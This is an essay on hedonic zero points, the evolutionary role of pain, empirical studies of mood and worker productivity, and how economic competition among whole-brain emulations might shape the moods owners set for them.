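The gaps are the same in each column, so a person choosing among these experiences would behave the same way under all three, even though nothing feels good in B and nothing feels bad in C. Yet most of us are sure that a bad headache is bad in itself, and not just worse than music.

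Tomasik considers several ways to define the zero point. One is to count an experience as above zero if we would rather have it than nothing. This fits the worker who may quit, but someone who knew exactly when she would die, and couldn't change it, would still feel the difference between pleasure and pain. Another is to count experiences as bad if we try to escape them and good if we seek them, but eating is both a pursuit of food and an escape from hunger. A third is to count a feeling as good if it leaves us content to carry on as we are. Someone sitting still for a dentist is also carrying on, though Tomasik replies that she would stop the pain if she could.

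He finds it more plausible that the distinction comes from how brains happen to be built, with one system for reward and another for punishment. If so, zero for an emulation would be roughly where both systems are quiet, and an engineer could look for it. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* quotes the philosopher Murat Aydede describing something similar, with pleasure and pain both fading towards a point of indifference in the middle. The paper also notes that many philosophers now deny that pleasure and pain share one scale.

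Skyrms and Narens (2018), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, propose using time to measure pleasure, as decision theorists use chance to measure preference. They argue that this gives a ratio scale, which has a true zero, like length, rather than a conventional one, like Celsius. Roughly, prolonging a neutral experience makes a life neither better nor worse. An emulation's owner could offer to pause her while another copy does the afternoon's work, and ask whether she would rather live through the afternoon herself. Her answer would be some evidence, though she might want to skip a pleasant afternoon because she was looking forward to the evening.

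There is also a view on which raising the scale would achieve nothing lasting. Many learning programs, and apparently the brain's dopamine system, use a prediction error, which measures how much better or worse things go than expected:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here V is the total reward that the agent expects from a given situation. Suppose a programmer adds c to every reward of an agent that runs forever. Once the agent has learned to expect this, each V rises by c/(1 − γ), and δ changes by

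c + γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = 0

If feeling good consisted of doing better than expected, the improvement would vanish as soon as the worker got used to it. Tomasik thinks this is an impoverished view of happiness. When a monkey learns that a tone means juice is coming, its dopamine begins to spike at the tone, but we know from our own experience that the pleasure comes with the drink. He also sees no reason in principle why someone couldn't enjoy a constant pleasant state for a long time. (Wanting something and liking it involve partly separate brain systems.)

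### Why evolution may have kept pain

If gradients of bliss would guide animals just as well, why evolution didn't produce them is a puzzle. Tomasik suggests this is partly because pain is a simpler solution. Making fire painful, for example, is a simpler way to keep an animal away from it than making everything else more pleasant.

An example from online discussions of the question shows how much a signal might save by going below zero. A robot brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces of rubbish, each equally often. Its trainer rewards it with chocolates and punishes it with lumps of coal, and a chocolate costs the same as a lump of coal. The robot only needs to learn that 11 is one better than 10 and 13 is two better than 11, so the trainer can choose any number of pieces as the zero point, where she gives neither chocolate nor coal.

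| | Zero at the median | Zero at the mean | No punishment | Bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for 10 pieces | −1 | −1.33 | 0 | 5 |
| Signal for 11 pieces | 0 | −0.33 | 1 | 6 |
| Signal for 13 pieces | 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 8 |
| Total cost at 1 per unit | 3 | 3.33 | 4 | 19 |
| Total cost if each signal costs its square | 5 | 4.67 | 10 | 125 |

If the resources a signal uses are proportional to its strength, setting zero at the median haul uses the least, a total of 3. Avoiding punishment altogether raises the total to 4. If resource use instead grows with the square of the signal's strength, so that a signal of 3 uses 9, setting zero at the mean haul uses the least, 4.67, and avoiding punishment raises the total to 10. The last column adds 5 to every signal on the painless scale to represent a life of bliss. This uses about six times the minimum in the first case and about 27 times the minimum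 in the second.

The schemes that use the fewest resources also keep the robot's average feeling close to zero. If the median haul produces a signal of zero, the robot's feeling averages 0.33. If the hauls were 10, 12 and 13 instead, the signals would be −2, 0 and 1, and the average would be −0.33. Whether the robot's life was good on balance would then depend on whether its unusual days tended to be very good or very bad.

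The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made the underlying argument about animals in 1995. He suggested that enjoyment and suffering both use energy, and that each further unit of either probably uses more than the last, which would explain why we feel fairly neutral most of the time. Tomasik adds that neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so a single system that signalled pain by firing slowly would have to fire quite fast whenever nothing was happening. Separate systems for pleasure and pain can both stay quiet until something matters.

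Pain may also teach faster than pleasure. In early experiments, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. One explanation is that with only two options, learning that one is wrong reveals that the other is right, while a correct answer might have been luck. An experiment that gave people four categories found no difference between punishment and reward. If this explanation is correct, the rats learned faster because punishment gave them more information, and a mild disappointment might have taught them as much.

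The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker explain in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005; published 2007) why the zero point might need to move. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that has a highest and a lowest reading and can't register very small differences. They compare it to an eye, which can't take in starlight and noon sunshine at one setting, so its pupil widens or narrows.

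Suppose, using invented figures, that happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. If the scale covers hauls from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit evenly, a tree that yields 120 feels only 0.02 better than one that yields 100, and she can't tell which to climb. If the scale covers only hauls from 50 to 150, the difference is 0.2 and the choice is easy. But if she moves to a valley where every tree yields more than 150, the scale has to shift too, or all the trees will feel equally good.

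Rayo and Becker show that, under their assumptions, the best instrument for telling the best action from a slightly worse one sets happiness at its maximum for every result that the best action makes more likely, and at its minimum for every result that it makes less likely. As the forager's sensitivity improves, the dividing line approaches the average result of her best option. Her brain has to keep estimating that line from her own past results and those of her peers. This would explain why we get used to success, compare ourselves with our neighbours, and keep drifting back to our long-term average happiness.

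The lowest reading in their model need not hurt. They label the ends of the scale 0 and 1 for convenience, and the bottom could be mild contentment. But the model does imply that the width of the scale matters. Suppose a worker's feelings run from −10 to 10 and she notices differences of 1, which gives her 20 distinguishable steps. If an engineer raises only the bottom, to 0, she has ten. If the engineer raises it to 5, she has five. Keeping all 20 above zero means raising the top to 20. A true shift therefore requires a brain that can feel better than any brain does now, and raising only the bottom would make her less discriminating. The Tübingen patient may have been close to the top of the scale at 4 volts, with no higher rating left to give if something good happened.

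### Which of these costs would software escape?

The robot's chocolates cost money, and an animal's feelings use energy that it must get from food. In an artificial agent, a reward typically takes up the same number of bits whether it is large, small or zero, so a painless scale costs nothing extra. The same is probably true of an emulation, since memory accounts for most of her hardware bill. But if the simulator saves work by skipping neurons while they are silent, a happier brain that kept more neurons active might cost more to run.

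The limited range is harder to escape. A 64-bit number holds about 16 digits, so a programmer could add a million to an agent's rewards without losing any precision that matters. But an emulation copies a brain, including the maximum rate at which its neurons can fire. An engineer could raise that limit in the program, but every circuit downstream would then receive a stronger signal, and nobody knows whether the result would be greater pleasure or something more like a seizure.

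An emulation would also inherit the human tendency to get used to things, which *The Other Side of Happiness* gives as one reason to be sceptical of Pearce. But adaptation in Rayo and Becker's sense changes which results count as good, and is compatible with a higher average mood. A worker could stop being thrilled by last year's salary while her good and bad days both felt better than ours. The engineer would have to raise the worker's hedonic set point and leave her moving reference point alone.

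A worker in a virtual body also has less need for pain as a warning. How much else she would lose with it is partly an empirical question, and a few people have lived with something like the edit.

### People who feel little pain

Pain researchers learned of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, when she was 66 and needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traced her condition to two genetic variants that appear to weaken an enzyme called FAAH. This enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than the comparison group's, and about three times as much of two related substances.

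The researchers describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Very hot chilli peppers left only a pleasant glow in her mouth. She had married, raised two children and stayed fit and active into her sixties, so she clearly did not lack motivation.

She had also burned and cut herself many times, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. She had broken a wrist without pain, and reported none from her hip, though the joint had degenerated severely by the time doctors replaced it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on how slow, reliable feedback keeps faster learning in check, adds that she broke an arm roller-skating as a child and went untreated until it had set at an odd angle. As an adult, she took in foster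 children who stole her savings. We can't tell whether a more anxious person would have foreseen the theft.

Most of this is encouraging for a worker in a virtual office, who would keep the calm without the burns or the ruined hip. The patient's memory is more of a concern. Habib and colleagues report that she had long tended to forget words mid-sentence and lose her keys, and mice without working FAAH also have short-term memory problems. An emulated lawyer with the same variants might be calm but forget a clause in a contract. The questionnaires also measure symptoms, so her scores of zero indicate no anxiety or depression, but not how far above hedonic zero she usually was.

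People born with no sense of pain fare much worse. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, they and people who have lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes accumulate unnoticed injuries that can eventually kill them. Even lying in bed does damage if nothing prompts a person to turn over. Members of the Marsili family in Italy feel pain, but only briefly. They break bones and collect scars but avoid the worst of these injuries, which suggests that even brief pain protects people a good deal.

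These people lack the information pain carries as well as its unpleasantness, so their injuries don't show that a painless warning would fail. The physician Paul Brand and his team spent years developing such a warning, using gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and alerted patients who couldn't feel them. The patients ignored the alerts because stopping was inconvenient and the damage would come later. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. The essay concludes that pain works because we can't dismiss it. We can push through it for a good enough reason, but it remains a reason to stop.

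This is the most serious evidence against gradients of bliss, though it isn't decisive. Brand's patients lost no pleasure when the glove alerted them or when they ignored it, while a worker whose bliss dropped from 12 to 7 would have pleasure to regain. Still, she might reasonably decide that 7 was good enough. We don't know whether she would treat the drop as urgently as we treat a burn, because nobody has lived that way.

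In desk work, dread of a deadline or a nagging sense that a figure is wrong serves the same purpose as the pain of a burn. Minsky thinks our minds contain "critics", processes that detect mistakes and flaws. In his view, someone who switched them all off would feel wonderful, have few worries or goals, and accomplish little. But he also thinks a wide range of moods is safe, so an engineer might be able to raise a worker's mood somewhat without switching off her critics. If the engineer went too far, the worker would be poorly placed to report it with her critics off. Her owner could restore her from a snapshot, but somebody else would first have to find the errors in her accounts.

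## Are happy workers more productive?

If a good mood makes a worker more productive, her owner has a financial reason to give her one, whether or not he cares how she feels. If an edit that cheered up the contract lawyer also raised her output by 12%, from 10.53 a day to about 11.79, the 0.53 left after running costs would become 1.79, and her owner would profit at least until rivals adopted the same edit. But if the most productive mood were an anxious one, which Bostrom thinks possible, he would have just as much reason to keep her anxious.

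### Choosing happy people and making people happy

Hanson thinks the world of emulations does well by utilitarian criteria, which for him means how many creatures find their lives worth living. His reason is that "productive people are happier". He also expects emulations to be married, religious, conscientious, extraverted and non-neurotic (not prone to anxiety and low moods), because people like that are more productive.

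This argument works even if happiness doesn't cause good work. If success makes people happy, or good health makes them both happy and productive, an employer who picks the best workers will still get a happier workforce than average. Even a weak link matters a lot when selection is this severe. Suppose happiness and productivity both follow a bell curve and the correlation between them is 0.2, an invented figure. The thousand most productive people out of eight billion would be more than five standard deviations above average in productivity. If the link holds at such extremes, they would average about one standard deviation above the mean in happiness, which is happier than roughly five people in six.

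Editing is different, because raising a worker's mood only improves her output if mood itself affects work. If a lawyer is happy because she wins her cases, cheering her up won't help her win more. There is some evidence that happiness follows success. *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) used data from American call centres where workers could report their mood and what had contributed most to it. Better moods went with higher output when workers named something at work, such as their boss or colleagues, but not when they named something outside work.

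So the useful evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to work changed people's moods.

### Comedy clips and arithmetic

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, made randomly chosen people happier and then paid them piece rates to add up numbers. In the main experiment, some participants watched a comedy clip and others a neutral one. In another, some participants were given fruit, chocolate and drinks. Those given the happier treatment were about 12% more productive. Participants who had recently experienced a bereavement or an illness in the family were less happy and less productive, but this is weaker evidence because grief affects people in other ways besides lowering their mood.

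A master's thesis by Totev (2015), *Does happiness increase productivity?*, also found that people worked better after a treatment that made them happier, which adds a little support. But FORRT's *Happiness and Time Preference* records a failed 2016 replication of a related experiment on whether happiness changes how people weigh present rewards against future ones. That experiment measured patience, not output, so its failure doesn't refute the arithmetic result, though it does suggest some caution about how much a brief lift in mood can do.

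How people expect a task to make them feel may affect how much they work as much as their current mood does. In one set of laboratory experiments, people who believed that a task would put them in a good mood did the most work, and people who believed it would spoil their mood did the least, whatever mood they had started in. This fits Pearce's idea that differences between feelings guide us. It also suggests that an engineer might get more work out of an emulation by making the end of a task feel good than by making the emulation feel good from the start.

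Laboratory experiments are short, but spurs are short-lived too. A more serious limitation is the mood people start in. Oswald and his colleagues cheered up people they hadn't selected for mood, while an owner would probably start a spur from a snapshot chosen because the worker already felt good.

### Rain on the call centre windows

In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) followed telesales workers at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months. Every Thursday they emailed the workers a row of five faces, from very sad to very happy, and asked how they had felt that week. They compared the answers of 1,157 workers with their sales.

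The researchers needed something that changed mood without affecting sales in any other way, so they used the view from the windows. Glass covered 59% of the outside walls at one centre and only 3% at another. Calls came from all over the country, and the phone system assigned them without regard to where the caller lived, so local rain could spoil a worker's view without changing whom she spoke to. Gloomy weather lowered both mood and sales in centres with many windows, but had little effect on either in centres with few. Traffic and illness are therefore unlikely explanations, because rain would cause them however many windows a centre had.

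To estimate the effect of mood, the researchers essentially divide the weather's effect on sales by its effect on happiness. They conclude that one extra point of happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, leads to about three more sales a week, a 12% increase on a base of 25. The estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from less than one extra sale to about six. For comparison, workers with at least a year's experience sold about 24% more than newer ones.

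Happier workers sold more mainly because they turned more of their calls into sales. They did not work longer hours or take fewer breaks. The gain was largest when they were persuading existing customers to renew a contract, and close to zero when they were simply taking orders. It was also larger in weeks when customers were more dissatisfied. So a good mood seems to have helped mainly with handling people. An emulated lawyer might benefit in the same way when negotiating a settlement, but there is less reason to expect a benefit when the lawyer is checking clauses alone.

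Coviello and colleagues found nearly the opposite in data on 2,720 workers at nine call centres belonging to one American retailer. Some of the workers rated their mood from "frustrated" to "unstoppable" when they logged in to a staff website. The researchers used two outside influences on mood to estimate its effect: rain and the result of the local sports team's game the day before. When workers were in a better mood, they took fewer calls per hour and spent more time off the phone. The length of their calls and their customers' satisfaction did not change.

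| Study | Outside influence | Change in mood | Change in output | Implied effect of one point better mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellet and colleagues | Gloomier view (one standard deviation) | −0.2 on a 0–10 scale | Sales down 2.6% | Sales up about 12% |
| Coviello and colleagues | Rain | −0.037 on a 1–5 scale | Calls per hour up 0.7% | Calls per hour down 19% |
| Coviello and colleagues | Team won the day before | +0.032 on a 1–5 scale | Calls per hour down 0.4% | Calls per hour down 13% |

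The large figures in the last column are scaled up from small changes in mood. In the American study, rain moved mood by less than a twenty-fifth of a point, so the one-point figure is 27 times any effect rain actually had. If rain or a game also affected work in some way other than through mood, for instance because people spent a few minutes talking about last night's win, the scaling would enlarge that error too. When the same worker is compared over time without using these outside influences, each extra point of happiness goes with about 1.4% more sales in Britain, and each extra point of mood goes with 1% fewer calls in America. Both teams think the raw figures are misleading, partly because a survey measures mood imprecisely.

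### Why might the two studies disagree?

Coviello and colleagues think the explanation is pay. Most of the American workers earned a fixed hourly wage, and good moods reduced these workers' output the most. The effect was weaker for workers with some performance pay, and it turned positive for those whose pay was mostly variable. In the British centres, most workers could earn a large bonus. Pay might matter because a cheerful worker can take a longer break without losing money on a fixed wage, but not on commission. However, workers earn a lot of commission partly by being good at the job, so the groups may differ in ways other than how they are paid.

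If this explanation is right, it is fairly good news for emulations, because Hanson expects their economy to use performance pay more. But a worker with 0.53 a day to spare can put very little pay at stake. Her employer would have to offer another reward, such as the chance to be copied for the next contract.

The results might also differ because the workers started in different moods. In the British survey, the most common answer was the saddest face, and the average was about 4 out of 10. In the American one, 70% of the answers were "good" or "unstoppable". If output rises with mood up to some point and then falls, both results could be right. Bellet and colleagues considered a version of this idea and thought it unlikely, because the happier half of their workers responded to mood in much the same way as the unhappier half. That isn't a very strong test, since the happier half of an unhappy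 workforce may still not be very happy. Bellet and colleagues leave open whether there is a best level of happiness for productivity.

Other field studies don't settle the disagreement. Nancy Rothbard and Steffanie Wilk studied call-centre staff at an insurance company and found that good and bad moods both affected productivity, good moods more strongly, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Waking Up on the Wrong Side of the Desk*. But the study included only 29 workers, according to CBS News, and Coviello and colleagues point out that it found no significant link between mood and calls per hour. They also mention research at Google, where employees became more satisfied and worked shorter hours after the share price rose. A rising share price may also change employees' career expectations, so we can't be sure that mood caused the shorter hours.

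### Is a low mood better for careful work?

Coviello and colleagues suggest that a worse mood could raise output by making workers less sociable, so that they spend less time chatting, or by making them more pessimistic when they don't know what will happen. Their data give some support to the second explanation. Pessimism might be useful in checking accounts for errors, since a pessimistic auditor might recheck a figure that a cheerful one would let through. None of these call centres employed people to do that kind of work.

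But Bellet and colleagues also describe an influential theory that people take a good mood as a sign that their surroundings are safe and things are going well. In laboratory experiments, people in good moods have thought more flexibly and creatively. That should help a lawyer looking for a new argument, but the researchers note that it may help much less when the job is to follow precise instructions.

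The best-known evidence that sadness improves judgement is a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. Students chose whether to press a button, then estimated how much control they had over whether a light came on. In some versions they had none. Students with depressive symptoms judged this fairly accurately, while the others tended to overestimate their control when the light came on often or when it won them money. Psychologists called this depressive realism. But when Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples in a 2022 paper, they did not find that people with more depressive symptoms were more realistic. In their online sample, those people tended to overestimate their control more. There is therefore little evidence that an owner could improve the judgement of emulated auditors by making them miserable.

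The case for anxiety is slightly better but still weak. Anxious people tend to show a larger electrical response in the brain just after they make a mistake, which suggests they monitor themselves more closely. But they don't generally make fewer mistakes on the tasks used in these experiments. One interpretation is that the extra monitoring only makes up for some of the attention they lose to worry.

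Very high moods have clearer drawbacks. In mania, a state of extreme elation or irritability that occurs in bipolar disorder, people often spend recklessly and start projects they can't finish. The man who became ecstatic when his doctors switched on an extra electrode contact would also have struggled to do office work in that state. Mania involves more than happiness, so an edit to mood alone might not have the same effects. But an engineer who raised mood by turning up the whole reward system might cause similar problems.

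An owner might therefore want different moods for different jobs. A negotiator who deals with angry clients could be more cheerful than an auditor, even if both were copies of the same woman. This would be easy with emulations but is almost impossible with human employees, who bring the same temperament to every task.

### From slightly happier to blissful

Weather and comedy clips change ordinary people's moods slightly and briefly. The proposal for emulations would keep unusually capable workers' moods far above normal, perhaps for years. A mood that helps for a week might make a worker complacent after a year, or she might get used to it and work as she did before, and we can't learn which from studying call centres.

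There is also a simple mathematical reason not to extrapolate. Suppose the lawyer's output, as a percentage of what she produces now, is

100 + 4m − m²

where m is the number of points by which an engineer raises her mood. The first small lift increases output at a rate of 4% per point, which is what an experimenter who made her slightly happier would observe. But the m² term grows faster than the 4m term, so each further point helps less, and eventually does harm. Output peaks where the two effects balance, at m = 2.

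| Rise in mood | Output, % of present | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 103 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 104 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 103 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 88 | −0.73 |

The numbers are invented, and the real curve could be flatter, or peak much higher or lower. But an experiment near m = 0 could not show whether the curve eventually falls. An owner who kept raising the worker's mood because of the early results would be losing money by the sixth point.

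The most productive mood may not be a pleasant one. Suppose the lawyer usually feels 3 points below hedonic zero at work. An owner who wants the most output will raise her mood by 2 points, to −1, which makes her more productive but leaves her slightly unhappy. She could still cover her running costs if her mood were raised by almost 5 points, to nearly +2, but the last three points would lower her output until she earned nothing beyond those costs.

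## Who would control the settings, and what would competition select for?

If the contract lawyer controlled her own mood, she would probably set it closer to +2 than to the −1 that would suit her owner, because she is the one who feels it.

Someone could control the lawyer's mood without owning her in other ways. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, treats control of a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. Plantation slaves had lost all three, but many slaves in the cities of the American South mostly arranged their own work and paid their owner a fixed sum and a share of their earnings. Control of mood would be a fourth right. The lawyer might keep her earnings and choose her clients, while the company that financed her hardware controlled her mood until she repaid the loan.

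### Who might hold the controls

The emulation herself has the simplest reason to want a good mood, since she is the one who feels it. One commenter at Overcoming Bias, imagining retirement as software, wanted simulated recreational drugs for time off and a real love of the work during working hours. An emulation who thought this way would stop raising her mood once doing so made her lose contracts she needed.

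She might also bargain over it. Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. For example, it can agree to what resources the copy starts with and that the copy ends when it can no longer pay its way. A minimum mood could be another term. But if that term cost her employer anything, he would have a reason to copy someone who hadn't asked for it.

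A group of the lawyer's copies could share the cost of the research. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that even an emulation who cared only about copies made from herself would want those copies to care equally about one another. Such a group would set its members' moods much as the lawyer would set her own, but if its members cared mainly about how fast the group grew, it would set them much as an owner would.

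Unlike a slave owner, an employer who hires free emulations needs them to agree to be copied, and a happier lawyer might accept a lower wage. So he has some reason to make her life seem worth living to her. But it may be cheaper to edit her to accept the terms without enjoying them.

A public authority elected by emulations would please its voters by raising their moods. One that served rich humans might want contented workers to keep the peace. Another commenter at Overcoming Bias expected emulations to spend their leisure thinking about how unfair it was that humans lived in luxury, and asked what would prevent a new French Revolution.

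An authority can also impose the same minimum mood on every competitor within its borders, so that none of them gains by choosing a less pleasant but more productive one, but it can't do this abroad. Shulman notes that if economies doubled every few weeks, a country with more productive workers could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might drop their rules to avoid that.

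### Why owners would choose the productive mood

In the lightly regulated economy that Bostrom considers, owners would choose the most productive mood for each job, so the question is how pleasant that mood would be.

Bostrom thinks human happiness is weak evidence about which moods competition would favor in emulations. Surveys find that most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If people have been moderately happy in most times, places and occupations, perhaps moderate happiness helps people function and would help emulations too. But our moods evolved among hunter-gatherers on the African savanna, and what worked for them may not work for an edited mind in a virtual office.

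He suggests the inference could fail if evolution made us more cheerful than our work required. This could have happened because cheerful people seem healthy, well regarded and confident of good fortune, which may have made them more popular. In that case, an owner could turn down his workers' moods without losing output, and might even gain some.

Emulations might still need to impress one another, but *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) gives reasons to doubt that good feeling would survive for this purpose. Much of the flamboyant display in nature comes from competition for mates, which emulations would not need because they reproduce by copying. Lenders already look at bank statements more than Rolex watches, and auditors could inspect an emulation directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying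 their own wealth.

Mood editing would further weaken cheerfulness as a signal of health or success, because anyone could be made cheerful. Clients might still like dealing with a cheerful lawyer, as the British telesales results suggest.

Bostrom thinks the most productive state could be "joyful eagerness", which might make the emulation economy close to paradise. But the most productive state could also be a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. In his worst case, someone is running on a steep treadmill and wishes she had never been born. Her next break is more than 49 years away, and it will also be her death. He doesn't predict this outcome, but he says we can't rule it out.

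Studies of human workers give little support to the treadmill but can't rule it out. Bostrom's conclusion seems right if owners care only about returns. Competition matters because it limits how far owners could act on anything else they cared about.

### How a 1% cost adds up

Suppose the lawyer produces 10 a day and costs 10 a day to run. If a mood edit lowers her output by 1%, she produces 9.90, so someone has to contribute 0.10 a day to keep her running.

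If workers have some slack, edited and unedited workers can both survive, but they may not multiply equally fast. Suppose two lineages, each consisting of all the copies of one person, spend everything they earn on hardware for the next round of copies. The unedited lineage produces 10.53 for every 10 it costs, so it grows by 5.3% a round. The edited lineage produces 1% less, or about 10.42, so it grows by only 4.2%. The edited lineage's size relative to the unedited one therefore falls by 1% each round, and after n rounds it is 0.99ⁿ of its starting value.

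| Rounds | Edited lineage relative to its rival | Edited workers per million, if the two began equal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 475,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 268,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 6,500 |

If the amount of hardware is fixed, the edited workers nearly disappear. If the economy grows fast enough to employ everyone, the edited lineage grows 64-fold over 100 rounds, while its rival grows 175-fold. Bostrom regards a shrinking share as a disaster even when no group dies out, because the faster growers use up space, matter and sunlight that could have supported more worthwhile lives.

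How quickly this happens depends on how long a round takes. Hanson assumes that the economy doubles every month, according to a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, and expects the whole era to last a year or two. If a round is one doubling, there would be only 12 to 24 rounds, and an edited lineage that lost 1% of its business in each would still be at 79% to 89% of its original relative size. But clients can change lawyers much faster than the economy doubles. At a thousand times human speed, a month contains more than 4,000 subjective weeks, so if rounds were weekly, the same 1% loss would eliminate the lineage well before the month was over.

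Luck would obscure the effect for a while. If luck also moved the ratio between the lineages up or down by about 10% each round, the edited lineage would have about a one in six chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. After 500 rounds, that chance would fall to about one in 80.

### Edits that cost nothing or raise output

If an edit costs nothing, lineages with and without it grow equally fast. Competition then doesn't determine mood, so the outcome depends on what the controller wants. An owner who doesn't care may never make the edit, but he has no financial reason to forbid it.

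Small preferences could then make a large difference. A reader's comment under Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* compares an emulated slave with a free worker who earns barely more than her running costs. Electricity and chips account for nearly all of the cost of either, so the same job might cost $1,000 with slave labour and $1,000.01 with free labour. A customer with even a slight preference for free labour would pay the extra cent. Customers who slightly preferred work by happy emulations would also pay for it if happiness added only a cent to the price.

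An edit that raised output by 1% would spread, even among owners who did not care how workers felt. After 100 rounds the edited lineage would be 2.7 times its initial relative size, and after 500 rounds about 145 times. But competition would favour raising mood further only up to the most productive point, which for the lawyer was −1.

The last step to a neutral mood may reduce her output only slightly, though. On her invented productivity curve, raising her mood d points above the most productive level lowers her output by d²/104 as a fraction of its peak. Half a point lowers it by 0.24% and one point by about 1%. If she can spare 1% of her output at the peak, she can move from −1 to hedonic zero. If the curve fell sharply on either side of its peak, giving up the same 1% would raise her mood much less.

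### Would emulations mostly be frustrated?

In "True Em Grit", a post at Overcoming Bias, Hanson was less cheerful about emulations' feelings than in his later book. He wrote that they should feel "hunger, pain, desire, and deep frustration, because such things are useful to feel". If he is right, removing these feelings would make workers less productive unless something else served the same purpose. One commenter hoped that specifically designed "carrots" could replace most of the "sticks", much as Pearce proposes.

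Another commenter argued that frustration would persist for a different reason. If emulations compete hard enough, the ones that spread will be those who most want whatever leads to more copies, such as computing power and energy. Their numbers will grow until resources run out, after which each emulation can have only one successor on average. Most of what they want will then be out of reach. If each wants ten successors, for example, nine out of ten of those wishes will fail.

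Someone replied that even if farmers raised so many pigs that one more would cost as much as it was worth, the pigs' goals wouldn't necessarily be frustrated. All the pigs could be happy, and if somebody engineered a happier pig, farmers could switch to it. The first commenter answered that breeders decide how many pigs there will be, and they probably select for cheap meat, so selection doesn't push pigs' minds in any particular direction. Emulations in Hanson's scenario do make choices that affect how many copies they have, so selection would shape what they want.

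Which of them is right seems to depend on who controls the copying. If emulations own themselves and decide when to copy, as in Hanson's 1994 essay, selection would favour those who want copies. If an owner decides, emulations are more like the pigs and needn't want copies. But the pig example shows only that a full population could be happy. An owner who selects for cheap legal work has no more reason to prefer happy lawyers than a breeder has to prefer happy pigs, unless happiness makes the lawyers cheaper or better at their work.

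Even when emulations control their own copying, an unmet desire for copies doesn't have to make them miserable. An emulated lawyer who works 12 hours a day and spends one of them brooding over a copy she couldn't afford loses about 8% of her output. Competition would favour someone who wanted copies just as much but took the disappointment well. Humans today also have little direct desire for descendants. Bostrom points out that men who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever they could, and very few do. The frustrated population the commenter describes would therefore appear only after many rounds of selection, or after someone had edited emulations to want copies more.

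### Losing everything except work

Scott Alexander expects competition to change much more than mood. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), he argues that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and one another would eliminate whatever doesn't maximise production, including love, family, art and hobbies. Someone might occasionally put a principle ahead of profit, but he expects such people to die out soon.

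In a song by Zack Davis, an emulation who drafts contracts starts to wonder about philosophy at work. In his review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander expects the employer to increase the emulation's dose of simulated stimulants rather than delete him. Alexander also worries about bosses controlling the switches to their workers' reward centres, which he considers a more abject condition than slavery.

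A worker in that position could feel very good. But if pleasure raises output only as a reward for finishing work, her employer has a reason to withhold it until the work is done. He could in principle keep her mood at 7 while she works and raise it to 12 when she finishes, as the argument for gradients of bliss suggests. If her brain can't go above 10, though, he might prefer to start her at 0 so that her mood improves more when she finishes.

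Bostrom's 2004 essay describes a similar danger, that minds that do nothing but work might outcompete "eudaemonic agents", his term for minds that remain conscious and keep up interests such as art, friendship and play. He gives three reasons why ordinary markets might not save the eudaemonic agents. More productive rivals could take their property, by force or by influencing governments. The agents' own descendants might lose interest in anything but work. And each person who wanted such minds to survive might leave others to pay for it.

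This argument applies most clearly to enjoyment that takes time. A lawyer who plays chess for an hour loses an hour's fees, but she may lose nothing by coming to enjoy drafting contracts more. Competition might therefore end her chess games and still leave her in a good mood. Bostrom would consider such a world impoverished even if her work felt pleasant, because much of what gives life meaning would be missing.

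A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* similarly predicts that emulations who let their beautiful virtual palaces distract them would lose to those who didn't care about their surroundings. Hanson replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. The same might be true of a good mood, provided it doesn't make the lawyer stop to savour it.

Hanson thinks extreme submission and overwork are unlikely. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that people today accept more dominance at work than foragers or farmers would have. He sees enough in common among all these people to expect emulations to remain recognisably human too.

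That history shows that people can work very long hours without losing their personalities, but none of their employers could edit them. A commenter at Overcoming Bias gives a better reason to doubt Alexander's prediction, which is that searching for edits uses money and engineers that a company could use elsewhere. If removing a lawyer's last interest in philosophy would raise her output by only a thousandth, a company may never search for the edit that would do it. But if the company ran enough copies of her, even that small gain could cover the cost of the search.

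### Docile workers

Caplan doesn't think owners would need to edit emulations much. At Econlib, he asks why owners who copy only a few people wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". In a later piece, he predicts that most emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He expects most people to see them as machines and the law to treat them that way. He also expects humans to decide, at first, which brains to copy.

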